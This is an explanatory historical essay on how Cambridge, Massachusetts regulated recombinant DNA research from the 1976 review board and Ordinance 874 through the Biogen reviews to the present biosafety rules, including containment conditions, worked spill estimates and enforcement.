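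Sorting claims by the kind of support they have is a promising method for laypeople because it requires little knowledge of the subject. Anyone can ask whether someone has tested a claim, how many times, and whether the test resembled conditions in a working laboratory. But arguments from theory are often correct. A biologist who says that useless genes burden a bacterium is drawing on a great deal of experience, even if nobody has tested the exact plasmid in question. A panel that gave such arguments no weight would ignore much of what experts know.

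Krimsky also directs his whole complaint at the proponents, but the critics were just as short of data. They could not point to anyone the research had made ill, and Sinsheimer was arguing from analogy too when he compared escaping vectors to DDT. Holding the proponents to a stricter standard is defensible if they carry the burden of proof, and the board seems to have taken this view. Still, the members must have discounted the critics' predictions a good deal, or they would not have voted unanimously to let the P3 work go ahead.

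Park and Thacher suggest judging the experts themselves. They note that senior officials also decide technical matters by relying on experts they find credible, and they see no reason why other people cannot do the same. Their questions include what an expert thinks about the role of technology in general, what the expert has done about the problems of working people, and what the expert stands to gain. The question about gain is useful because a scientist whose career depends on an experiment may well be too optimistic about it without being dishonest. The other two look more like a test of whether the expert shares your politics, which has very little bearing on whether a microbiologist is right about how long K-12 lives in the bowel.

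Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that the scientists' willingness to pause their work was noble, but that residents took it as an admission of guilt. They reasoned that scientists would not accept limits on harmless research. The inference is partly fair, since people rarely give up something they value for no reason, but a pause during a period of uncertainty doesn't prove danger. Treating it as proof also gives scientists a reason to keep quiet about their next worry, which would leave the public worse off.

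Much of what is known about the board's reasoning comes through Krimsky, who sat on it and later wrote a history of the controversy. Leber counts him among the writers who turned the Cambridge episode into a myth of public participation. His account can be checked against the Recombinant DNA History Collection, which the historian Charles Weiner started at MIT in 1975. Weiner gathered interviews, recordings and press cuttings while the events were still going on, so his interviews are less affected by fading memories. But an interviewer's questions shape the answers, and Leber writes that the collection was meant to refute the idea of a neutral and objective science. Krimsky also used the collection for his book, so the two sources are not independent.

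Singer is a better check on Krimsky's account, because she had helped to defend NIH's rules and had no reason to flatter a board that found them too weak. She called the board's report "worthy" and said that it must surely quiet doubts about whether the public could deal intelligently with complex technical issues. Her praise supports Krimsky's claim that the members understood the arguments, but it does not confirm his description of what they distrusted.

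### Emotion and character

Krimsky's account makes the board sound like a panel of sceptical examiners. Craig Waddell, who studies rhetoric, thinks this leaves out the influence of what classical rhetoric calls *ethos*, the character of the speaker, and *pathos*, the emotions of the audience. According to Charles Bazerman's *Introduction* to a group of papers on the rhetoric of science, Waddell's first article on the board found that appeals to character and emotion drove its decisions behind a public facade of rational argument. Waddell (1990), in *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process*, then argued that emotional appeals play a vital role in science policy despite a cultural bias against them, and that the character of the audience largely determines which appeals seem appropriate.

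"Nonrational" seems like the wrong word for at least some of this. A layperson who cannot check a scientist's data has good reason to ask whether the scientist is careful and candid. Daniel Branton's dismissive reply to the *Boston Phoenix* in June gave residents some evidence of how seriously he took their concern, though none about the bacterium. But the safety of a P3 laboratory depends partly on the people in charge, so their character is relevant to judging the risk.

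Emotion is a harder case. Both camps appealed to it, one with the promise of a cure for cancer and the other with the threat of an epidemic. Waddell proposes asking whether an appeal is appropriate, rather than whether it is rational or emotional. He says he wants to open the emotional side of decisions to more criticism. That is a reasonable aim, because if board members feel they must present every reason as a technical one, nobody can examine the fears and hopes that move them.

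Waddell uses an idea from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer to answer the objection that "appropriate" could mean whatever a given audience likes. In this view, people inherit values and prejudices from their culture, and these change over time but are stable enough to serve as standards across many situations. People can tell good prejudices from bad ones by testing them against experience.

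This reply does not help much in the case of Cambridge. Residents had lived through polluted rivers and bad workplaces, which had tested their suspicion of large institutions many times. But nobody had experienced an accident with recombinant DNA, so nobody could say whether fear of one was a good prejudice or a bad one. The test of appropriateness also does not apply to the factual part of the question, such as whether K-12 can pass on a plasmid in the gut, because the answer does not depend on the values of the people asking. The members' feelings were relevant to whether residents should accept a small and poorly understood risk for the sake of somebody else's research, because that does depend on their values.

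Singer warned policymakers in the same talk that "levels of anxiety are often unrelated to levels of risk". She was surely right, and the warning applies to low anxiety too. She also acknowledged that successful research depends on enthusiasm and acting quickly on exciting ideas, and that NIH's rules caused delays that were frustrating as well as useful. Some of the scientists who told the board that the work was safe were impatient to get on with it.

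## What did the board decide, and what did its conditions require?

The board unanimously found that P3 recombinant DNA research could go ahead in Cambridge, as long as the laboratories followed the NIH guidelines and met several further conditions. The board sent its report to the health commissioner on 21 December 1976, and the council received it at a special meeting on 5 January 1977.

The council extended the moratorium by 30 days that night, after Mayor Vellucci's proposal for another 90 failed, Dalton reported. The second three-month ban was due to end at about that time, so the extension ran until roughly the date in February when the council voted on the conditions. The delay did not hold up Harvard, whose P3 rooms would not be ready until May or June, but MIT's P3 laboratories were already ready.

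### The finding, and who should decide

The board judged the research and the conditions together. Without the conditions, the research would not have met the members' standard of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", so the decision depended on the details of the conditions.

In a passage of the report that Krimsky quotes beside Park and Thacher's article, the members also wrote that the pursuit of knowledge does not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". They wanted decisions about such risks taken out of "the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

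This resembles the rule that a doctor needs a patient's informed consent, but a city cannot ask each of its 100,000 or so residents. In Cambridge, eight people who had spent 100 hours on the subject supplied the informed judgment, and nine elected councillors gave the official consent. This reasonably approximates what the board wanted, but it leaves out everyone who lives elsewhere. Branton had annoyed residents in June by remarking that an escaped organism would be the world's problem. His point counts against letting one city's consent settle the matter. The principle also covers only the risks of doing research. People who would die without a drug that the research might produce had no say either, although the board could fairly reply that its charge did not include the benefits.

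Maxine Singer of NIH partly agreed. In a talk printed by the House Committee on Science and Technology, she accepted that scientists and the public should consider the ethics of future applications, with even wider participation than the safety rules had involved, and decide together which areas of research to encourage and which might need safeguards. But she argued that nobody could take responsibility for applying knowledge before anyone had acquired it, and she called demands to do so "a sham". The board wanted the public to debate whether all knowledge is worth pursuing, a question people can only usefully settle beforehand. That question was legitimate but very hard to answer, because Singer was surely right that nobody in 1977 could list the uses of such a young technique.

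### What the ordinance added to the federal rules

On 7 February 1977 the council put the conditions into the city's health code as Ordinance 874. The ordinance begins by requiring "all recombinant DNA experiments" in Cambridge to conform strictly to the NIH guidelines. The guidelines now applied to anyone in the city, including a company that paid for its own research. Future NIH amendments would apply automatically, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still ties the city's rules to the guidelines and their amendments.

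The council then added the board's conditions, a limit on the most hazardous work, and a new city committee to enforce all the rules. The National Library of Medicine cites two of the additions, mandatory safety training and seats for technicians on the universities' biohazards committees, as examples of how Cambridge went further than NIH.

| Subject | What Ordinance 874 required | What this added to the NIH guidelines |
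|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone doing rDNA experiments in Cambridge | Coverage of work without NIH money |
| Manual and training | A manual of procedures for every containment level, which the city reviews; safety training for all laboratory staff | City review, and compulsory training |
| Universities' biohazards committees | Members from various disciplines, technicians, and at least one resident with no tie to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board approves | Technicians and a resident on committees that NIH already required |
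| Hosts for P3 work | An NIH-certified host-vector system of at least EK2 | An end to P3 work with ordinary K-12 (EK1), which NIH accepted for some experiments |
| Tests on the bacteria | Screening of host strains for purity; tests of the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics | Checks on the strain actually in use, on top of NIH's certification of its type |
| Monitoring of workers | A good-faith attempt to detect the host organism or its components in workers, including in their gut bacteria | Evidence from people, where the EK2 limit relied on laboratory tests |
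| Illness | Full investigation of unusual illnesses among workers, with a detailed report to the health commissioner | Reports to a city official |
| Ceiling | No experiment that NIH rated as more hazardous than P3 with EK2 | A ban on work that NIH allowed under P4 or EK3 containment |
| Relaxed ratings | City approval for any experiment that NIH moved below its level of 23 June 1976 | A local check on NIH's changes of mind |
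| Pests | P2 and P3 premises effectively free of rodents and insects | Probably little, since the clause refers back to existing laws |
| Penalties | $200 for each day of violation; the commissioner may close the facility | Local penalties, where NIH could withdraw research money |
| Oversight | A Cambridge Biohazards Committee (CBC) that reviews every proposal and visits laboratories | A public body above the universities' own committees |

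The ceiling's wording bans experiments that NIH would have allowed in a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host, and is therefore broader than the ban on research needing P4 that Scheffler describes. Nobody had an EK3 host yet, so in 1977 the difference was theoretical.

If NIH tightened its guidelines, the stricter version applied in Cambridge immediately, but if NIH loosened them, researchers needed the CBC's approval before using the lower level. The council therefore delegated most of the technical work to NIH without trusting it to decide alone when the danger had passed. This was sensible for a city with no molecular biologists on its staff, although it gave the CBC the difficult job of judging whether the experts it had relied on to set the levels were now being too lax.

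Some of the conditions are oddly worded as recommendations. Institutions "shall" prepare a manual, but the universities' committees "should" be broad-based and "should" include a resident. The council probably copied the board's advice into law without making every recommendation a requirement. A university that left the resident's seat empty could have argued that it had only ignored a suggestion, but the argument would probably have failed because the CBC had instructions to see that institutions met all the conditions.

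### What the EK2 rule does in a spill

The EK2 limit lets the marker on the vector survive in at most one cell in 100 million. Imagine that a worker drops a flask holding 100 millilitres of a dense culture, with a billion bacteria in each millilitre. The number of cells on the floor is

100 × 10⁹ = 10¹¹

and the number in which the marker survives is at most

10¹¹ × 10⁻⁸ = 1,000.

Most of these would stay in the room, because a P3 laboratory has inward air flow and double doors. If one cell in a thousand leaves, on a shoe or in somebody's throat, about one surviving cell gets out. The general formula is

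survivors outside = cells spilled × fraction that leaves the room × fraction that survives.

The same spill with ordinary K-12 has no such limit. If one cell in a hundred survived, there would be a billion survivors on the floor and a million outside. The one in a thousand and the one in a hundred are made up, since nobody had good figures for either. But the formula shows why the guidelines' designers wanted both kinds of barrier. Each multiplies the other's protection, so a poor laboratory with a very weak bacterium can be safer than a good laboratory with a hardy one.

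The numbers grow in proportion to the size of the spill. Academic work generally used cultures of less than 10 litres, according to Scheffler. Spilling a full 10-litre vessel would put 10¹³ cells on the floor, of which at most 100,000 would keep the marker and about 100 would leave the room.

The calculation counts opportunities for harm but doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. A surviving cell would still have to find somewhere to live, and its foreign gene would have to do something dangerous there. But one cell that settled in the gut would have about a million descendants after 20 divisions, so the difference between one survivor and a hundred might not matter much.

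The limit is also only as reliable as the laboratory test it is based on. If the strain survived a thousand times better in the human gut than in that test, the dropped flask would leave a million surviving cells on the floor and a thousand outside.

### Meselson's reservation

Meselson's one reservation about the report concerned the EK2 rule. He told Dalton that the board's requirements "would be safe for p-4 experiments", meaning that they called for more protection than P3 experiments needed. He also said he didn't think any of the other 12 NIH-funded research sites had such a rule.

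The spill example supports the first part of his complaint. Under the same assumptions, if a P4 laboratory let out a thousand times fewer cells than a P3 one, dropping the flask of ordinary K-12 there would release about a thousand survivors. Dropping the EK2 strain in the P3 laboratory would release about one. P4 would have to be a million times tighter than P3 to release as few. If the EK2 test was anywhere near accurate, Cambridge's P3 work would be safer in this respect than P4 work with an ordinary strain.

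Meselson's claim about the other sites is harder to accept. If Hayes was right that the rule originated in Michigan, at least one other university already had the rule that Meselson thought was unique to Cambridge. Michigan may not have been one of the 12 sites, or Meselson may not have known about its rule.

Hayes answered that NIH might later move some experiments from P4 down to P3, and the board wanted an extra precaution in place if it did. This is a good reason to require EK2 for the downgraded experiments, but a weaker one for experiments that NIH had always rated P3 and considered safe with ordinary K-12. The board could have limited the rule to downgraded experiments, and the ordinance eventually gave the CBC a veto over those. But the broad rule was much easier to check, because an inspector needed to know only the laboratory and the host, not each experiment's rating history. It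 also covered any experiments that NIH had rated too low from the start.

### Checking that the weak strain stays weak

The EK2 rule depends on the condition on strain purity, because the one-in-100-million limit applies only to the certified strain and not to contaminating bacteria. If one cell in a million in the dropped culture were a hardy *E. coli* from somebody's hands that had picked up the plasmid, the spill would contain 100,000 hardy cells carrying the foreign DNA, a hundred times as many as the survivors that EK2 allows. Sloppy technique could therefore remove most of the rule's benefit even in a laboratory that obeyed it.

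The antibiotic tests address one of the exceptions NIH had conceded, that foreign genes could help a bacterium in a patient taking the drug it resists. Knowing which drugs an organism resists also helps a doctor treat an infected worker. But the ordinance does not require a laboratory to destroy an organism that resists several common antibiotics, or to move it to a higher containment level. It leaves any such rule to the manual or the CBC.

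Monitoring workers was the most ambitious of the health conditions, so the council required only that institutions try "in good faith" within "the limitation of the available technology". A stool sample contains an enormous number of bacteria, and the one of interest may be extremely rare. Antibiotic resistance also helps here. If a technician spreads the sample on a plate containing the drug that the organism resists, most other bacteria die and even a rare cell can grow into a visible colony. Some ordinary gut bacteria resist the same drugs, though, so any colony needs further investigation.

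How often a laboratory tests also matters, but the ordinance set no schedule. K-12 normally passes through the bowel without colonizing it, so a worker who swallowed some might show no trace of it a few weeks later. Monthly tests would catch a strain that had colonized the bowel, which is the more worrying event, but would miss most cases where the bacteria only passed through. Those cases would be the best warning that people were swallowing bacteria at work.

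### Committees, inspectors and fines

The other conditions concern people's habits more than bacteria. The manual had to cover "all levels of containment", including the P1 and P2 work that the city manager had left out of the board's charge. The CBC could also compare the written procedures with what it saw on a visit.

Technicians, who had also testified to the board, know how people work when the professor is away. The ordinance also required the CBC to develop a procedure for people in the universities to report violations to it. A technician who had seen a colleague pipetting by mouth could therefore go to a city body instead of a committee whose members might include the colleague's employer.

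The CBC would have five members, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The health commissioner and the head of the Health Policy Board, or people they chose, would fill two seats, and the city manager would appoint at least three more members. James Sullivan, the city manager who had picked the review board, would therefore pick most of its successor. The ordinance does not require the CBC's members to be laypeople, or to be scientists, and it does not bar people who work at Harvard or MIT. The council did require the universities' committees to include someone from outside.

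The fine of $200 a day was small for institutions of this size. A full year of violations would cost $73,000, and daily fines would take almost seven years to reach the $500,000 that NIH had provided for Harvard's laboratory. The commissioner's power to close a facility was a much stronger threat, because a closed laboratory would stop publishing while its competitors carried on. The council also specified that if a court struck down one section, the others would stay in force, which was prudent given how unsure Massachusetts officials were about their power over research.

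### What the board asked of the federal government

The board could not bind anyone outside Cambridge, so it addressed some of its recommendations to the federal government. Park and Thacher list three: extend the NIH guidelines to industry, keep a registry of people who work in recombinant DNA laboratories, and pay for health monitoring.

People who disagreed about much else supported the proposal on industry. In the talk printed by the House Committee on Science and Technology, Singer called it an "urgent need" to bring work without federal money under enforceable rules. NIH had no authority to do this, and she thought it was the wrong agency because it was a main sponsor of the research. At a National Academy of Sciences forum that March, an official of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union made the same case on behalf of employees. Park and Thacher report him as saying that the NIH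 guidelines were ludicrous as protection for workers in industry. By the time Singer and the official spoke, Ordinance 874 had already put such work under enforceable rules in Cambridge.

The board wanted the registry to help detect illnesses that take years to appear. Krimsky thought the NIH guidelines concentrated on the short-term risk of spreading organisms, and he explained that a registry would make long-term studies of workers' health possible. The registry had to be national because Cambridge had too few workers. If laboratory work doubled the rate of a cancer that normally strikes one person in 10,000 each year, 500 workers in Cambridge would have an average of one case in ten years instead of half a case, and nobody could tell the difference from chance. Among 20,000 workers across the country, there would be about 40 cases instead of 20 over the same period, which is far outside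 the usual random variation.

The local rule about "unusual illnesses" would reveal a strange infection in one laboratory within days, but it would be nearly useless for detecting a modest rise in a common disease, because no single case would look unusual.

### Slightly stricter, or much stricter?

Contemporaries disagreed about how far the board had gone beyond the NIH guidelines. *Doomsday*, a Time magazine article on the controversy, called the board's standards "only slightly more strict", and The Harvard Crimson later used nearly the same words. Park and Thacher called them "significantly stricter". Singer counted the Cambridge City Council among the public bodies that had endorsed the NIH guidelines.

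Some scientists felt held back by Cambridge's stricter rules. Soon after the ordinance passed, David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, wrote to the university's provost that he wanted to do research that was "legal by NIH" but that Cambridge forbade, adding, "We need to be cloning now." Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, conceded that as far as he knew no other place in the world had such prohibitions, and that many local biologists felt severely handicapped against colleagues elsewhere. But Scheffler, who found both letters, reports that Chalfen was unmoved and saw any lack of suitably safe organisms as "a motivation to create them".

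Both descriptions can be true, because the effect depended on the experiment. For P1 or P2 work, the ordinance required a manual, some training and some extra tests. For P3 work, it required a host that NIH had certified as EK2, and there were only a few. Singer said in March that the lack of certified hosts and vectors was already making some experiments impossible under the NIH rules alone. The Cambridge rule extended the shortage to P3 experiments that could have used ordinary K-12 elsewhere. For those experiments, and for any above the ceiling, "slightly more strict" meant waiting or moving. Hayes had defended the EK2 rule partly because he expected it to cause researchers little trouble, and he seems to have been wrong about that in the short run.

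### The vote, and the ban that failed

Before the council's regular meeting on 7 February, its Ordinance Committee considered 17 proposed amendments to the draft ordinance and passed all but three. Eight of those that passed came from the board, and The Harvard Crimson reported that they formed the basis of the law. Vellucci proposed an amendment to ban the research completely. When it failed, he joined the other eight councillors in passing the ordinance 9–0.

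The mayor voted for the new law but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition to it. He also read out a letter that he said he had sent to Senator Edward Kennedy, asking for a congressional investigation and for NIH to withdraw its funding. The unanimous vote therefore doesn't show that the board had persuaded him.

It is unclear how close Vellucci came to winning a ban. Park and Thacher wrote later that year that a law banning P3 and P4 research indefinitely had lost by only 6 votes to 5. That cannot have been a council vote, because the council had only nine members. The City of Cambridge ordinance records the final vote as nine in favour, none against and nobody absent, and the July moratorium had passed 5–4. The Crimson's two reports on the February meeting give no count for the ban, and they describe a ban on all the research, not just P3 and P4, so Park and Thacher may have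 had a different proposal in mind.

If the figure is a mistake, the intended figure was most likely 5–4, which fits both the size of the council and the claim that the ban nearly passed. A 5–4 vote would also mean that the council was almost as divided after the board's report as before it. But this is a guess, and it is safer to say only that the ban failed.

Two councillors told Park and Thacher that many residents were suspicious of the Harvard project, and some people wanted an outright ban. Park and Thacher thought the board might have taken a stronger stand if those residents had organised and made themselves heard. They also thought that a representative committee under worldwide scrutiny was unlikely to move far from a moderate position. This is plausible, though the members may simply have believed that a ban was unnecessary.

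Barbara Ackermann, who had steered the board's proposals through the committee, argued against a ban. She called the research worthwhile and said the city couldn't stop it anyway, because scientists who lost the use of their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Nobody could secretly build a P3 laboratory in a basement, but a ban in one city would surely have moved some of the work to places with weaker rules. The ordinance's ceiling has the same drawback, because it kept the most hazardous experiments out of Cambridge and left other communities to decide whether to accept them. Ackermann said afterwards that a ban would not have been "a serious crime", but that other cities would take the moderate decision more seriously.

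The fiercest argument at the meeting was about money. Vellucci wanted Harvard and MIT to pay for the CBC, which he expected to cost between $11,000 and $24,000 a year. Councillor Francis Duehay replied that there might be a conflict of interest if the institutions doing the research also paid for its regulation, much as Singer worried about NIH policing research it sponsored. A Harvard official expected the cost to exceed Vellucci's figures and said the money would be sought from federal sources outside NIH and perhaps from private foundations.

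## What became of the conditions after 1977?

The city appointed the Cambridge Biohazards Committee (CBC) in May 1977, but four months later it had not met. Scientists at MIT had been doing recombinant DNA experiments since the spring, as Templeton reports in *Cambridge Councilor Criticizes DNA Monitoring Committee*. The ordinance required the CBC to review every proposal, so the main local check on the research did not operate for several months. An assistant to the city manager blamed summer holidays. David Clem, the councillor who raised the matter, pointed out that the Health Policy Board had met several times that summer despite having 15 members to the CBC's five.

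### The committee gets to work

The CBC was meeting by December, but none of its members had served on the review board. Dahl's *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* reports that the CBC's chairman, Donald Dressler, asked three former board members what the committee was supposed to do. Daniel Hayes thought Harvard and MIT were responsible for following the NIH guidelines, and that the CBC should inspect laboratories, keep in touch with researchers and sometimes sit in on the universities' own committees. He thought it might also propose rules for other dangerous work, such as cancer and radiation experiments. Sheldon Krimsky wanted it to promote safety training and explain the research to the public, because people who live near laboratories "have a right to know what experiments are underway".

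Five part-time volunteers could do Hayes's version of the job, but Krimsky's needed staff. The ordinance allowed the city manager to staff the committee but did not specify where the money would come from. The angry February debate over charging the universities decided nothing, so the city presumably paid.

The CBC did carry out inspections. In October 1978 its members toured Harvard's new P3 laboratory, which had cost $600,000. *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory* (Chira, 1978) describes them questioning the university's safety officer closely about accidents and waste. Dressler said they had to consider even improbable events such as vandalism. The committee approved the laboratory within about ten days. By then, Harvard's own biohazards committee in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences included a laboratory employee and a community member, as the board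 had advised.

It is much harder to tell whether anyone followed the conditions on strain purity, antibiotic resistance and workers' gut bacteria. An inspector can see a door or a waste filter on a tour, but the tests for these conditions leave only laboratory records. Neither the Crimson's reports nor Scheffler's history states whether the universities ran the tests, and neither mentions any fine or closure under the ordinance.

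In this period, Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher, was accused of running experiments above the containment level of his laboratory. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard filed a report only after a local citizen had complained to NIH. The Medical School and NIH later concluded that Thomas had essentially followed the guidelines, although he lacked NIH's approval for the experiments. The Medical School is in Boston, so the Cambridge ordinance would not have applied, but the case supports the board's view that a university's own committee should not be the only place to take a complaint.

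### NIH lowers its levels

NIH was already reconsidering its guidelines. Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School told The Harvard Crimson that much of the evidence at an open meeting in December 1977 suggested the research was far less dangerous than people had assumed. By June 1978 NIH had proposed lower containment for work with certain viruses. It also wanted to let university committees give preliminary approval, so that experiments could start before NIH reviewed them.

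These changes would leave Harvard with an expensive laboratory it did not need. Chira reported in October that none of the experiments Harvard's scientists were planning would require a P3 facility under the new rules. Walter Gilbert, the molecular biologist who supervised the laboratory, said, "It'll be used anyway—we hope."

Harvard meanwhile lobbied Congress for a law that would extend the NIH guidelines to all researchers, including companies, and override stricter local rules. It also formed a group called "Friends of DNA" with two other universities. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research*, an article from the time that Cambridge University Press put online in 2021, describes two House bills from the spring of 1978. One barred states and cities from setting their own standards. The other let a state regulate only when this was "necessary" to protect local health. That test usually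 requires strict proof, and the Cambridge ordinance would probably have failed it, since the review board had acted because nobody could prove anything. Senator Kennedy opposed a strong override, and Congress never passed a law. Cambridge therefore kept its power to regulate, and companies remained free of the federal rules.

Each time NIH relaxed its guidelines, it could also narrow both Cambridge's ban and the board's EK2 rule without a council vote. If NIH moved an experiment it had rated P4 in 1976 to P3 with an EK2 host, the experiment was no longer above Cambridge's ceiling, though it still needed the CBC's approval. If NIH moved an experiment from P3 to P2, the researcher could use ordinary K-12 once the CBC approved, because the EK2 rule covered only experiments "undertaken at the P3 level". The CBC was the only local body that could slow these changes.

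In *Send In The Clones* (1978), Chira mentions a scientist who predicted that the gap between the national and local rules would lead to another confrontation between Harvard and Cambridge. It didn't, perhaps partly because the local rules had stopped working. According to Scheffler, the CBC's chairman reported in the spring of 1979 that it had lost so many members that there would be "no duly constituted committee" to enforce them. By then the council had also cancelled the DNA rules through a 1978 ordinance creating the post of health commissioner, and nobody at City Hall noticed for two years.

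*City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) quotes Vellucci as believing that "someone connected with the universities" had tampered with the law. Harvard's lobbying shows that it had a motive, but he offered no evidence, and a drafting mistake is much more likely. The universities still had to obey NIH to keep their grants, so they were freed only from the city's extra conditions. Depending on when in 1978 the new ordinance passed, the CBC may have approved Harvard's laboratory under a law that no longer existed.

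### Biogen and the second review

Scheffler reports that the lapse of the 1977 rules came to light through a letter Biogen sent the CBC in 1980, asking about building a laboratory in East Cambridge for research and some manufacturing. Biogen had grown out of a 1978 meeting of scientists in Geneva, several of them from Harvard and MIT, and Gilbert was a founder.

The company said publicly that the city's history was an attraction. The Harvard Crimson's *The Gene Splicers Return* (1980) quotes its lawyer on "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge." The company also let the city know that it had other options and would take about 100 jobs with it if it left.

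At a three-hour hearing on Biogen's plans in October, Mary Nicoloro, who lived nearby and had sat on the review board, said every mother in East Cambridge was "very frightened", according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans* (1980). She wanted such facilities in isolated areas. Her board had unanimously approved P3 work at the universities, but manufacturing might use far more bacteria, and the Biogen site was in her own neighbourhood. Krimsky asked for a licensing system. Gilbert answered that a company's research was narrower than a university's and in some ways less risky. Biogen planned mostly P1 and P2 work, with one P3 room.

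In November the council re-enacted the lapsed ordinance and recalled the review board to study manufacturing. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980), Vellucci argued that new rules were needed because a firm without federal money could ignore NIH and "just tell us to go to hell". He was not quite right, since the re-enacted ordinance covered "all recombinant DNA experiments" whoever paid for them. But there was a real gap, because a lawyer could have argued that a production run is not an experiment.

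Bob Neer led the second review. Biogen addressed him as the review board's chairman, but the Crimson later called him chairman of the CBC and Hayes chairman of the board, so the two bodies seem to have worked closely together. The task had changed since 1976. James Sullivan, still the city manager, had told the first board to make sure that public safety always came first. He now said that the board's purpose would "not be to obstruct companies", and that the city wanted to tell them its guidelines.

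The board still asked awkward questions. It learned that wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old served many buildings near the site and often leaked into basements. Nobody could say whether Biogen's drains would connect to them. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before releasing it. One member asked whether the site was zoned for the work, which the others had overlooked. The same member sat on a city agency that helped arrange a $4.5 million construction loan for Biogen. If the loan was already expected, this looks like a more serious conflict of interest than the one that seems to have lost Comunale his vote in 1976.

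Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but it objected to a public review of its permit every year. The company was about to spend millions of dollars on a building, and each review would give the city a chance to close it. The council agreed to an annual inspection instead. In April 1981 it passed the new ordinance 8–1, with Vellucci voting against, and Biogen's president said the ordinance held "no surprises".

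The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* lists the main provisions, which required large-scale work to follow the NIH guidelines, employees to have health checks, and firms to give advance warning of riskier research. Vellucci had wanted to ban P3 work by private firms. The council also settled the old argument about money by making firms and Harvard share the cost of an enforcement staff. Councillor Saundra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Nobody seems to have answered Francis Duehay's 1977 worry about regulators who depend on the people they regulate. A compulsory charge is safer than a voluntary contribution, though, because a firm can't withdraw it when it dislikes a decision.

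One amendment required laboratories to be "totally and completely free" of rodents and insects. Hayes told the council that this was impossible, because laboratories keep animals and animals bring insects. The 1977 ordinance had required only that premises be "effectively free" of them, and even that was hard for Harvard, whose P3 rooms were in a building that Chira called insect-infested.

### Five gallons down a sink

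In the spring of 1982 Biogen applied to build a pilot plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the scale the city's rules allowed. No residents came to the hearings to object, which the CBC's chairman called "the biggest news". Then, on 4 June, a technician at Biogen's laboratory poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink.

Five gallons is about 19 litres. If the culture was dense, up to 190,000 surviving cells could have entered the sewer, even from a strain that met the EK2 limit, unless something downstream killed them. A 100-millilitre flask dropped in a P3 laboratory would release about one surviving cell, but air locks and inward air flow do not contain liquid that goes down the plumbing.

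Biogen said the bacteria were "not a dangerous organism", and Scheffler reports no evidence to the contrary. But the company's president sampled water from sewer drains near the laboratory and answered pointed questions from city officials. Scheffler records no fine. A penalty of a few hundred dollars would have meant little to Biogen, while a delay to its pilot plant could have been very expensive. The plant opened about a year later, and Vellucci joked at the ribbon-cutting that the firm's treasurer was on his way to the city offices with the tax payments.

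The board asked in December 1980 where Biogen's waste would go, and Vellucci had brought up sewers in 1976. Many people at the time probably found these questions crude compared with arguments about plasmids, but the accident that later happened was the kind the board and Vellucci had asked about.

### What survives

The present rules are in Chapter 8.20 of the municipal code, which dates from 1993. They use biosafety levels 1 to 4 (BSL-1 to BSL-4, or BL4 in the ordinance), which correspond roughly to P1 to P4. *Policies and Procedures* (2017), from the Cambridge Biosafety Committee (the renamed CBC), adds the details.

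| Condition in 1977 | Present rule |
|---|---|
| Safety manual and training | Survives. The committee reviews the manual and the training programme. |
| A resident on each institution's committee ("should") | Stronger. Two community members with no professional or financial tie to the institution, at least one of them a Cambridge resident. |
| Technicians on those committees | Gone from the city's rules. |
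| EK2 host for all P3 work | Gone. |
| Tests of strain purity and antibiotic resistance | Gone. |
| Monitoring of workers' gut bacteria | Gone. Each institution designs a medical surveillance programme, which the committee must approve. |
| Report of all unusual illnesses | Narrower. Institutions report significant illnesses and accidents related to recombinant DNA within 30 days, and dangerous releases within 24 hours. |
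| Nothing above P3 with EK2 | A ban on BL4 work only. |
| CBC approval for each experiment that NIH relaxes | The health commissioner has 60 days to act on an NIH amendment. Silence counts as approval. |
| Premises free of pests | An effective pest control programme. |
| $200 a day, and closure | $300 a day for each violation. Closure normally requires a hearing. |

The conditions that survived mostly concern people and procedures, while those that disappeared mostly concern the bacterium. This makes sense because a test designed for K-12 is of little use to a company that works with human cells or viruses, but every laboratory needs trained staff and a plan for accidents.

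The change to illness reports is more of a loss. Under the present rule, someone must decide that an illness is related to recombinant DNA before it has to be reported, when the cause may still be unknown. The fine rose from $200 to $300, but consumer prices more than doubled between 1977 and 1993, so its real value fell by over a third.

Today, a permit applicant submits floor plans, the safety manual, a waste protocol and the names of the community members, then presents at a committee meeting. Members visit the laboratory before work begins. For a BSL-3 laboratory, the applicant must hire an independent specialist to test the facility and give 30 days' notice before using agents that need that level. Krimsky's right to know has limits, because applicants can redact confidential details, which the committee discusses in private if it needs them. Separate city rules cover biological agents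 that contain no recombinant DNA, much as Hayes suggested in 1977.

Permits now come up for renewal every year, which Biogen had fought. But the city can refuse to renew one only after a hearing and a finding that the holder has materially broken the rules.

The annual fee depends on floor area and ranged from $325 to $1,300 under the 2017 procedures. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee, told Cambridge Day that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits. If they all paid fees in that range, the city would collect between $42,250 and $169,000 a year, enough for a very small staff.

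### The rules spread

Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Princeton in New Jersey and Amherst in Massachusetts passed their own laws soon after 1977, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cities seek tight guidelines on genetic engineering*. Cities around Boston did the same when companies began looking for sites there. Waltham passed an ordinance in January 1981, and one of its councillors said the city wanted protection "if the federal guidelines should suddenly be repealed". Chapter 8.20 also provides for this by keeping the last version of the NIH guidelines in force if NIH ever abolishes them.

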